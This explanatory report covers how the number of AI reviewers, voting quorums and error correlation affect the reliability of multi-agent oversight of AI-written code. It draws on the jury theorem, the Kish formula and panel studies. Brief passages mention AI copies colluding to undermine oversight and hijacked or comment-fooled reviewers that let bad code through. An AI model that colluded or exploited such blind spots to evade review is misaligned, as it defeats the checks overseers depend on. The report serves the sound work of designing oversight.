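# Group size and reliability in multi-agent AI oversight and debate

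## The question and the terms it needs

In multi-agent oversight, several AI agents check one piece of work, usually produced by another AI system, and a rule combines their answers into a single verdict. An agent is one running instance of an AI model that gives its own answer, and two agents may be copies of the same model. The group size, N, is the number of agents whose answers the rule combines. Researchers have tried groups from two agents to more than a thousand. They disagree about how much extra agents improve the verdict, and about whether a group must reach some minimum size to help at all.

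Suppose an AI coding agent has written a program, and a company must accept or reject it. The program may work, or it may contain an error that exposes customers' passwords. The company can ask one, three, or thirty AI reviewers for an opinion.

Companies already face this choice. Programmers submit each change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reads before it is merged. Of the 33,596 agent-written pull requests studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% had no recorded review and about 23% had been reviewed only by agents. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a commercial service that assigns a team of agents to each pull request, with more agents for larger changes. A review costs $15 to $25 on average, and a person still gives the final approval.

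### Three arrangements

A vote without contact is the simplest way to use several reviewers. Each one receives the program and the same instructions, sees nothing the others wrote, and returns "accept" or "reject". A script counts the answers. Under a majority vote, the answer of more than half the agents wins. Thirty reviewers can split evenly, so the company needs either a rule for ties or an odd N. When more than two answers are possible, the usual rule is a plurality vote, in which the most common answer wins. Papers often call this a majority vote too. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), for example, uses that name for a formula that picks the most frequent answer. Copies of one model can still disagree, because a language model picks its words at random from a probability distribution. The company may also prefer a different quorum, the number of agents that must report a problem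 before the group reports one. A cautious company could set it at one, so that a single objection stops the program. The jury theorem, the classical argument for large panels, concerns votes like these among voters who err independently.

Discussion followed by a vote begins the same way, with each agent answering alone. In every later round, each agent reads all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and may revise its answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the group votes. A reviewer that overlooked the password error can learn of it from one that spotted it, but two reviewers that overlooked the error may also persuade the third to drop its objection. Researchers call this arrangement "multi-agent debate", although no agent has to take a side and there is no judge.

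In debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, one agent argues that the program is safe, another argues that it is not, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides between them. If the program contains the password error, the opposing agent has an incentive to find it and point to the line, so the judge only has to check that line. The meaning of group size is less obvious here, because the number of debaters normally stays at two. An overseer with more resources would add judges, or rerun the debate and combine the outcomes.

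Working products mix these forms. Anthropic's agents search for bugs in parallel, which resembles a vote with no communication between agents and a quorum of one. A checking step then removes false alarms before a person sees the list.

### Why overseers want many cheap checkers

Part of the reason is the volume of code. A Harvard study by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, summarized in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, found that AI tools raised the amount of code developers produced by 30% with no statistically significant gain in finished software. The average time to review and merge a change rose from about seven days to ten and a half. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, reported in Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of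 AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves somewhat less weight, but it is consistent with the Harvard study.

The other part is difficulty. Scalable oversight is the problem of whether a limited overseer can judge and steer a more capable system while spending far fewer resources. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the method has to work even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it assesses. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify it, but if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can quickly judge whether the flaw is real. Many such tasks have no automatic test. One reason, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026),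 is that their goals are subjective or fuzzy, so some human judgment is needed.

Checking can also take less computation than writing. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI runs on every internal pull request. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search, but showing that a change is wrong takes a few targeted guesses and tests. In an experiment, the reviewer caught a large share of known serious errors with a small fraction of the tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and the usual measure of its cost) that the writer had used. The test set held only errors that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so the experiment could not measure how many errors remained undiscovered. The reviewer also lost accuracy faster on AI-written code than on human-written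 code as its token limit fell.

A company that has one cheap reviewer can run thirty copies of it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can copy software agents easily and spread the cost of training over millions of instances. An overseer can then arrange checks in layers. Shah and colleagues suggest that a cheap monitor look at everything and pass suspicious or unclear cases to more capable, more expensive monitors.

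The ease of copying is also the main worry. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes on the same programs. The error correlation ρ measures this tendency on a scale from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (the agents always fail together). Copies may also collude, which Hammond and colleagues observe would immediately undermine oversight schemes, since these tend to rely on agents with different objectives. Both concerns are realistic in software. In the survey Kerner reported, 47% of respondents worked in organizations that rely on AI coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

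### Reliability and robustness

A group's reliability is how often its final answer is right. Its robustness is how well that reliability holds up when some agents are faulty or hostile, or when agents make the same mistakes. A group can be reliable without being robust. Thirty copies of one model might judge 95 of every 100 ordinary programs correctly and still approve every program that contains a comment written to fool that model. An attacker who knows the trick will send only such programs, and the 95% figure would then not measure the group's usefulness.

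The choice of quorum affects robustness in ways that reliability alone does not show. With a quorum of one, where a single objection rejects a program, one hijacked reviewer can block every good program but cannot get a bad one through, because the other reviewers can still object. If the company requires unanimous objections to reject a program, one hijacked reviewer can no longer block good programs by itself, but it can let in every bad one by always answering "accept".

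Other sources define reliability and robustness differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, takes its definitions from international standards. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance across varied circumstances. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as one of four dimensions of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety, and measures all four separately from accuracy. It leaves out adversarial attacks. Under its definitions, an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time scores well on consistency, so the paper's reliability scores do not translate into the chance that a panel reaches the right verdict.

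Even "how often the answer is right" hides a choice, because it counts a missed bug and a false alarm as equal errors. Trębacz and colleagues put the trade into a formula. The value of showing a developer a suspected bug is

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where P(correct) is the probability that the suspicion is right, C_saved is the damage avoided if it is, and the other two costs are the developer's time to check it and the harm that a false alarm does. They accepted some missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, on the ground that developers stop using a noisy tool. A company guarding passwords might choose the opposite, and the same thirty reviewers with a different quorum would serve it better.

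### Five meanings of "critical group size"

Claims that a group of agents has a critical size run together at least five different quantities.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even size | The smallest group that beats a named single agent. | If five cheap reviewers judge programs better than one expensive reviewer and four do not, it is five. |
| Target size | The smallest group that reaches a required reliability. | If a company wants 99 right verdicts in 100 and needs eleven reviewers to get them, it is eleven. |
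| Tolerance size | The smallest group that stays reliable with a given number of faulty agents in it. | For agents that must agree among themselves with one faulty member, the classical answer is four. |
| Ceiling | The reliability, or effective number of agents, that no further addition of agents can exceed. | Thirty reviewers that always fail together do no better than one. |
| Agreement limit | The group size above which agents no longer settle on a common answer. | If forty reviewers can still converge on a verdict and fifty cannot, it lies between the two. |

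The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents that would provide as much information as the correlated group. Break-even size, target size and tolerance size are each the minimum group size for a particular job. The ceiling and the agreement limit apply to large groups, where adding agents stops helping or starts to do harm.

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and García, 2024) uses "critical group size" for an agreement limit, the size beyond which a population of agents becomes very unlikely to align on one opinion. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) gives their figure for Llama 3 70B as about 50, with only lower bounds of roughly 1,000 for more capable models. A reader who mistook 50 for a minimum would build Llama 3 70B groups larger than that, which are very unlikely to agree.

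The tolerance size of four comes from a classical rule that *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) applies to language models. Under this rule, a group that must reach agreement with B faulty members needs N ≥ 3B + 1 members in total. Thirty reviewers could therefore tolerate nine faulty ones, and tolerating ten would require thirty-one. The rule covers agents that have to agree by exchanging messages. If a trusted script counts the votes and every non-faulty reviewer votes correctly, a correct majority needs only 2B + 1 reviewers, or three when one is faulty.

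*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a sufficient condition on group size for majority voting. When the number of agents, N, exceeds K/Δ², the probability of a right answer has a guaranteed lower bound. K is the number of possible answers, and Δ reflects how clearly the agents' initial beliefs favor the right one. The condition may be far from necessary, so a smaller group could reach the same reliability.

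Some of these sizes may not exist. If a company demands 99% reliability and the ceiling for its reviewers is 96%, there is no target size, and buying more reviewers to reach 99% is a waste. The ceiling depends on how correlated the reviewers' errors are. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) includes a proof that a committee of any fixed size loses all its advantage over one agent as its members' errors become perfectly correlated.

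A group's critical size depends on what the group is compared with. Suppose a company wants to know how many cheap reviewers it needs to match a single reviewer. Three may be enough to match one of the cheap reviewers working alone. Matching a reviewer built on a stronger model may take thirty, or the group's reliability may level off before it catches up. The answer can change again in a matched-budget comparison, where one cheap reviewer may use as much computation as the whole group. For debate before a judge, the usual single-agent comparison is consultancy, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as one model arguing for an answer while a weaker judge questions it.

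### Conflicting advice

Published recommendations on group size are hard to reconcile when the comparison behind them is left unstated. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) collects findings on the number of agents from papers that appeared between 2023 and early 2025. One group of researchers recommended three agents as the best balance of quality, ease of agreement and cost, and noted that odd numbers avoid ties. Two others found that performance peaked at four. Another measured clear gains from three agents to five but very little from five to nine, while a fifth reported a significant drop between five and ten. On mathematics problems, accuracy kept rising up to seven agents. Li and colleagues, who only sampled answers and voted, still saw modest gains at forty, and Qian and colleagues found that performance grew logarithmically in networks of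 more than a thousand agents.

These numbers measure different things. Three is a judgment about value for money, and four is a peak on particular tasks, one of them text summarization. Five is roughly where a curve flattened, so it is a rough estimate of where a ceiling starts to limit gains. Forty comes from agents that voted without communicating, so it doesn't show how many agents can usefully read one another's answers. The thousand-agent networks ran only because their designers severely limited how much of the conversation each agent passed on.

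Differences in method also explain some of the conflict. Tillmann found that many of the studies do not report standard errors, so a peak at four agents may be noise. Tillmann also found that most of the studies compared their groups with a single agent and seldom with another group.

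## Majority votes of independent agents

Majority voting among agents that don't communicate has the oldest and most complete theory of the three arrangements. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet developed it in 1785 while studying how the size of a voting body affects its chance of deciding correctly. Papers on combining AI agents still start from his result, the jury theorem.

### The theorem and its premises

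The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out what Condorcet assumed. For reviewers who accept or reject a program, the premises are these:

- There are two possible answers. One of them is right, whatever the reviewers think.
- Every agent has the same individual accuracy p, and p is greater than 1/2.
- The agents' errors are independent. Learning that one reviewer misjudged a program gives the company no information about whether another did.
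- The group decides by majority vote.

With an odd N, the group is right when at least (N + 1)/2 agents are right. The probability of that is

R(N) = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where k is the number of agents that are right and C(N, k) counts the ways to pick those k agents out of N. For three agents of accuracy 0.6, the sum has two terms. Exactly two agents are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

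| Group size N | Majority right, p = 0.6 | Majority right, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 94.2% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 98.0% |
| 17 | 80.1% | 99.7% |

Condorcet concluded that a group's reliability rises with each step from one odd size to the next and approaches 100% as the group grows without limit. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, points out that the limit follows from the law of large numbers, which was already known, and that the steady rise was Condorcet's own contribution. The steady rise is also the result that matters when choosing between three reviewers and five. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), which extends the theorem to agents with calibrated confidence, separates the two results because only the first applies to groups of finite size.

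Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves the rise by asking what two extra agents can change. They matter only when a single vote decides the existing group. If the wrong answer leads by one vote, the newcomers overturn it when both are right. If the right answer leads by one, they overturn it when both are wrong. Subtracting the losses from the gains leaves

R(N + 2) − R(N) = (2p − 1) × C(N, (N + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((N + 1)/2).

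Everything after the first factor is positive when p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of 2p − 1 determines whether adding agents helps. When p exceeds 1/2, going from one agent to three already improves accuracy, so the theorem sets no minimum group size for voting to help. At p = 0.6, that step adds 4.8 percentage points, the next adds 3.5 and the one after that adds 2.8. But three independent agents are at most about 9.6 points more accurate than one, and this maximum occurs near p = 0.79.

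When p is below 1/2, the same formula gives larger groups a lower chance of reaching the right majority. Agents of accuracy 0.4 reach it 35.2% of the time in a group of three and 19.9% of the time in a group of seventeen. A company that knew its reviewers were this inaccurate could do well by reversing their verdict, but companies rarely know this. Without reversal, the best panel is a single agent.

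If two agents vote and a fair coin settles disagreements, both are right with probability p² and they split with probability 2p(1 − p). The pair is therefore right with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as one agent alone. Adding an agent to any odd-sized group likewise leaves its accuracy unchanged, because the new agent is exactly as likely to turn a correct one-vote lead into a tie as an incorrect one. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that a majority vote of fourteen advisers of accuracy 0.7 is right 93.8% of the time, and the formula gives the same figure for thirteen.

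A second reviewer becomes useful if a person handles the ties. Two independent agents that are each 80% accurate agree on 68% of programs, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time.

### Target size and break-even size

Target size and break-even size do exist under Condorcet's premises, and the binomial formula gives both. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, use a standard inequality to bound the majority's accuracy from below:

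R(N) ≥ 1 − exp(−2N(p − 1/2)²).

If the company accepts an error rate of δ, a group of ln(1/δ) / [2(p − 1/2)²] agents is therefore always enough. For agents of accuracy p = 0.8 and a target of 99% correct verdicts, the bound gives 4.61 / 0.18 = 25.6 agents, or 27 after rounding up to an odd number. The exact binomial sum shows that 13 are enough, since 11 agents reach 98.8% and 13 reach 99.3%. For agents of accuracy 0.6, the bound gives 231 and the exact sum gives 133.

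So the bound overstates the number of agents needed by roughly a factor of two in these cases. It is more useful for showing how the required group size scales with accuracy. Halving each agent's advantage over a coin toss quadruples the number of agents the bound requires, and at an accuracy of 0.51 it takes about 23,000 agents to guarantee 99% majority accuracy. When accuracies are close to 1/2, improving the agents helps far more than adding more of them.

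Suppose one strong reviewer has accuracy 0.8 and several weaker reviewers each have accuracy 0.6. A majority vote of fifteen weaker reviewers is correct 78.7% of the time, and a vote of seventeen is correct 80.1% of the time, so the break-even size is seventeen. Against a reviewer of accuracy 0.9, it is forty-one. The group's accuracy rises smoothly with size, with no jump at the break-even point.

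A single agent can be more accurate than a majority vote with the same total budget. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, study voters whose accuracy starts at 1/2 and rises linearly with the time each one spends. If one voter working alone would reach 0.8, three voters with a third of the time each reach only 0.6, and their majority is right 64.8% of the time. With nine voters, the figure falls to about 58%. Three voters beat the lone voter at every budget only if each one's accuracy rises more than three times as fast as the lone voter's. These results depend heavily on the assumption of linear improvement. If an agent's accuracy levels off early, some of its time could go to other agents at little loss.

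### Reading a split vote

The margin of a majority vote helps show how reliable the result is. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the winning answer is right are (p / (1 − p))^m, where p is each agent's accuracy and m is the margin in votes. For a given margin, group size doesn't affect these odds. A 9–8 vote among agents of accuracy 0.6 is 60% likely to be right, the same as one such agent's answer, even though seventeen-agent majorities are right 80% of the time on average. In the fourteen-adviser panel of Sasahara and colleagues, an 8–6 result lowers the chance that the majority is right from 93.8% to 84.5%. An overseer could therefore send narrow votes to a stronger reviewer.

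Dissent alone is not a reason to distrust the majority. With twenty independent advisers of accuracy 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers land on each side in about 61% of cases. As such panels grow, visible disagreement becomes more common and the majority becomes more accurate. Sasahara and colleagues still advise keeping a minority's warning in view when it concerns a serious risk. This advice suits a company worried about exposed passwords, where a reviewer that has found the leak deserves more weight than its single vote.

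### Agents of unequal accuracy

Real panels mix strong and weak agents, so adding members does not always make the majority more reliable. If two agents of accuracy 0.6 join one of accuracy 0.8, the majority of the three is right 74.4% of the time, which is worse than the strong agent alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes differences in competence as the main threat to the idea that larger groups judge better. If each new member is weaker than the last, reliability can fall as the group grows, even toward 1/2.

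Arrhenius and Markström report that, for a fixed group size and average accuracy, a group of equally accurate voters is the least reliable. Three voters with accuracy 0.7 reach 78.4% by majority vote, while a group with accuracies 1, 1 and 0.1, which has the same average, is always right. They observe that the whole gain comes from the two perfect voters. Variety in skill has no value of its own here, and replacing a good reviewer with a bad one still makes the group less reliable.

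Weighted voting avoids the damage. When errors are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each vote the weight log[p / (1 − p)], which is zero for a coin-tosser and negative for an agent that is usually wrong. An agent of accuracy 0.8 gets a weight of 1.39 and one of accuracy 0.6 gets 0.41, so it takes four unanimous weak agents to outvote the strong one. Adding those four raises reliability only from 80% to 80.5%. The company also has to estimate every agent's accuracy from cases where it already knows the answer.

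Fortuna and Bertalanič tested equal-weight votes among different open-weight models. They chose the best combination of five models on half of their questions and scored it on the rest. The group reached 83.2%, about 22 points above its average member but more than three points below its best member, which scored 86.8%. The best member beat the group in all ten random splits of the questions. Shared mistakes may explain some of the shortfall, but an equal vote among models this uneven would struggle even without them.

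### More than two answers

A reviewer that must name the faulty line has hundreds of possible answers, so its accuracy may be well under 1/2. Plurality voting, in which the most common answer wins, can still work with such reviewers. The political theorists List and Goodin showed in 2001 that independent voters with identical probabilities converge on the right answer as the group grows if each is more likely to pick it than any particular wrong one. An agent that picks the right line 40% of the time and two wrong lines 30% of the time each meets this condition. A strict majority rule would fail with a large group of these agents, because the right answer's share of the vote would settle at 40%. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) states that plurality is right at least as often as strict majority, because any answer with a strict majority is also the most common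 one.

The price is a larger group. Above K/Δ² agents, the guarantee in *Debate or Vote* is

P(right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²),

where K is again the number of answers and Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and its nearest rival. With the 40–30–30 agent, K is 3 and Δ is 0.1, so the bound gives no guarantee at all up to 300 agents and needs nearly 3,000 to guarantee 99%. It is very loose, as a normal approximation puts the actual requirement under 500. Either number is out of proportion to the three or five reviewers that most systems use.

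Majority voting is also less useful when agents give many different answers. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, Chang and Chang (2025) gave 1,500 diagnostic cases to models released in 2024. When the models had to choose from 30 listed diseases, accuracy was 95–97%. When they could write any diagnosis, agreement fell sharply and accuracy dropped to 73–78%. Voting was not the only problem, because many of the cases were underspecified and described only symptoms. Still, the experiment suggests that an overseer should turn open questions into a short list of answers before taking a vote, if the list can be trusted to contain the right one.

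### Questions of mixed difficulty

The theorem requires p to exceed 1/2 on the question being voted on, but a benchmark score is an average over questions. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time on half of all programs and 45% of the time on the other half, where a misleading comment or an unusual design tends to fool it. Its average accuracy is 70%. The table compares the majority accuracy the theorem predicts for p = 0.7 with the actual majority accuracy.

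| Group size N | Every program has p = 0.7 | Half have p = 0.95, half p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.9% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| 17 | 96.0% | 66.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

Majority voting makes the verdict nearly certain to be right on easy programs and increasingly likely to be wrong on misleading ones. Beyond three agents, the losses on misleading programs outweigh the gains on easy ones. Vote counts do not reveal which programs are misleading because, as Sasahara and colleagues note, agents with accuracy 0.45 split in the same proportions as agents with accuracy 0.55.

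The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension, identified by the philosopher Franz Dietrich, between the premises of independence and competence. Voters who see the same evidence are independent only if that evidence is held fixed, and when the fixed evidence is misleading, most voters are wrong. Copies of one AI model are an unusually clear example. Their answers to a single question are independent if drawn separately with the same prompt and settings, but the competence premise fails because p does not exceed 1/2 on every question.

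Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a weaker theorem for this situation. It requires only that accuracy p exceeds 1/2 by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The majority's reliability then still rises with odd N, but it converges to the share of questions on which p is above 1/2, plus half the share on which p is exactly 1/2. For example, if agents have accuracy 0.7 on four questions in five and 0.3 on the fifth, reliability rises from 62% with one agent toward 80% as N grows. The agent in the table doesn't meet the requirement, because its accuracy is 0.45 on half its programs and never 0.55, so its majority vote can become less reliable as N grows.

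As more copies of a model vote, the accuracy of their plurality vote approaches a limit, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this limit for groups of up to 30 copies of each of 13 open-weight models, on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Going from two agents to thirty raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. On a set of school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of thirty agents was right reached 54.4%, against 34.3% for a single agent, so the right answer was often present but outvoted. A prediction based only on each question's spread of answers matched the observed accuracy to within half a point on average.

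These models were small, and most had to answer before explaining. The two that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from using thirty agents, so the prompt partly explains the near-zero gain. Whatever the prompt, more votes help only where the most common answer is already right.

A better way of combining agents' answers can recover some of the loss. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) models questions of varying difficulty, on which agents succeed together and fail together. It proves that a rule using more information than the vote count can beat majority voting, even when the difficulty of each question is unknown.

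### Two kinds of error and the choice of quorum

Majorities can also fail when misses are much more common than false alarms. Consider reviewers that each catch 40% of bad programs and raise a false alarm on 5% of good ones. If half the programs are bad, each reviewer is right 67.5% of the time. Using that number in the binomial formula gives 86.8% accuracy for a majority of nine. The true figure is 63.3%, which is worse than one reviewer, because usually fewer than five of the nine object to a bad program. The majority catches 35.2% of bad programs with three reviewers, 26.7% with nine and 19.9% with seventeen.

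Changing the quorum repairs this without changing the reviewers. For nine of them:

| Objections needed to reject | Bad programs caught | Good programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 76.8% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 51.7% | 0.06% |
| 5 (majority) | 26.7% | 0.003% |

With a quorum of two, the group catches more than twice as many bad programs as a single reviewer and rejects only slightly more good ones. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule. For both kinds of error to shrink as the group grows, the quorum, as a share of the group, must lie between the individual false-alarm rate and the individual catch rate, here 5% and 40%. As the group grows, the share of reviewers who object then settles above the quorum for a bad program and below it for a good one.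 Eighteen reviewers with a quorum of four, the same share as two of nine, catch 96.7% of bad programs and reject 1.1% of good ones. A majority vote satisfies the rule only when individuals catch more than half of bad cases and raise false alarms on fewer than half of good ones.

Marshall and colleagues conclude that majority voting is suboptimal in most of the decision problems they examined. Their analysis concerns animals and assumes that each individual already balances its own misses and false alarms as well as it can. When danger is rare or false alarms are especially harmful, individuals are reluctant to object and may catch less than half of real dangers, so the group needs a quorum smaller than a majority. When danger is common or misses are especially harmful, individuals object so readily that the group may need more than a majority. By the same reasoning, an overseer who has told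 every AI reviewer to report only serious, certain problems should lower the quorum.

The rule guarantees success only for large groups, so a small group needs an exact calculation of its error rates. With nine agents, a quorum of one objection is 11%, well inside the permitted range, but it rejects 37% of good programs. The choice of quorum also depends on the proportion of bad programs. If only one program in a hundred is bad, about 12% of the programs rejected under a quorum of two are actually bad, compared with 48% under a quorum of three. A company whose developers ignore tools that raise many false alarms might prefer a quorum of three, even though it misses more bad programs.

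The appendix of *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) compares ways of combining three classifiers that identify who is speaking in recordings of city council meetings. The classifiers differ mainly in the examples and audio context they receive. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision for speakers from the public, with 93.0% of those labels correct. Accepting a label from either of two classifiers gave the highest recall, finding 85.4% of such speakers. A majority vote of three gave the best balance of precision and recall.

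In the same experiment, the three classifiers were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate. By the theorem, a majority vote would have been 94.3% accurate if their errors had been independent. The measured accuracy was 87.7%, one point better than the best classifier alone. The paper attributes the shortfall to weak positive correlation, but the correlation seems stronger than that, since about seven-eighths of the predicted gain is missing and all three classifiers ran on the same underlying model.

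## Shared errors and the effective number of agents

The three speech classifiers in the council-meeting experiment gained little from voting because they made some of the same mistakes. Studies of larger and more varied groups show the same problem and give an overseer a way to estimate how many independent opinions a group is equivalent to.

These studies call an agent that grades text a judge, and a voting group of judges a panel or jury. The agents vote without reading one another's answers, so these terms do not refer to debate before a judge.

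### Why agents fail on the same items

Copies of one model err independently on any single program, but across many programs their errors are correlated, because some programs fool the model more often than others. Let q be the probability that a copy judges a particular program correctly, and let p be the average of q over all programs. The error correlation between two copies is then

ρ = Var(q) / [p(1 − p)],

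where Var(q) is the variance of q across programs. The correlation is 0 if every program is equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always gets some programs right and always gets the rest wrong. Take the reviewer from the previous section that is right 95% of the time on half of all programs and 45% of the time on the misleading half. Its ρ is 0.0625 / 0.21, or about 0.30. If one copy errs, there is a 92% chance that the program is a misleading one, so the other copies are likely to err too.

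Errors among real copies can be much more strongly correlated than that. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled single models repeatedly on LLMBar, an adversarial benchmark that asks the agent to pick the better answer in each of 419 pairs. The correlation between copies' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five, a difference well within the noise for 419 items. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* reports a similarly small benefit for 28 models that screened factual claims, mathematical solutions, code and common misconceptions. Taking the majority of three samples from one model lowered the combined loss from wrong acceptances and wrong rejections by only 0.001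 on average.

Models from different developers share fewer errors, but they still share many. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to overlapping training data, similar preferences from later training, and cues in the prompt that every agent reads. For example, many models share preferences about style and give higher scores to answers that are longer, more fluent or better formatted, whether or not the content is better.

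An overseer who sees only the scores cannot detect such a bias. Shin and Sala (2026) prove this in *VoirDire* for a simple case in which each score mixes a quality signal with a style signal. Swapping the roles of the two signals leaves the statistical pattern of the scores unchanged, so even with unlimited data the overseer cannot tell whether the panel agrees about quality or style.

### The Kish formula

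Score each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p), and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average score adds up N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances between pairs:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

An average over M independent agents would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of agents:

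M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Leslie Kish used this formula in survey sampling, where people from one neighborhood tend to answer alike. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation ρ | N = 3 | N = 9 | N = 30 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Once ρ, the correlation between agents' errors, is moderate, reducing it helps more than adding agents. For example, nine agents with ρ = 0.2 provide more information than any number of agents with ρ = 0.4.

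### Nine models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives the most complete measurement of a mixed panel. The panel had nine models from 2024 and 2025, drawn from seven families (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek). They answered 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as the right answer. Kohli then added RewardBench, where the model chooses the better of two responses.

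| Dataset | Mean ρ | Effective number of agents | Panel of nine | Best member | Prediction for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

For the last column, Kohli simulated votes in which each model kept its own pattern of mistakes at each of three levels of human disagreement but erred independently of the others. On the three inference datasets, the real panel fell 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points short of this prediction. Items that people find hard do not explain the shortfall. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar human disagreement, the average correlation on MNLI dropped from 0.391 to 0.060. The models must therefore share difficulties that people don't have,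 or don't have on the same items. One was a tendency to call pairs contradictory when they were not, which accounted for about half of the mix-ups on the 51 MNLI items that all nine models got wrong.

Some of these errors are debatable, because the test deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the most disputed third of the data, and on 22 of them no label had the support of half the annotators. But the effective number of agents was only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, so disputed labels account for a small part of the problem.

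Five models provided an average of 1.96 effective agents, which is 90% of what all nine provided and 77% of the theoretical ceiling of 2.56 for this correlation. The last four models together added 0.22 effective agents.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence of correctness than it would have been with independent errors. All nine models gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent. Agreement was still informative, because the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where any model dissented.

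Kohli tried several ways to raise the effective number. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' answers left it between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Mixing developers helped little. Pairs of models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel raised its accuracy by 1.3 points, and dropping any one of five other models also helped.

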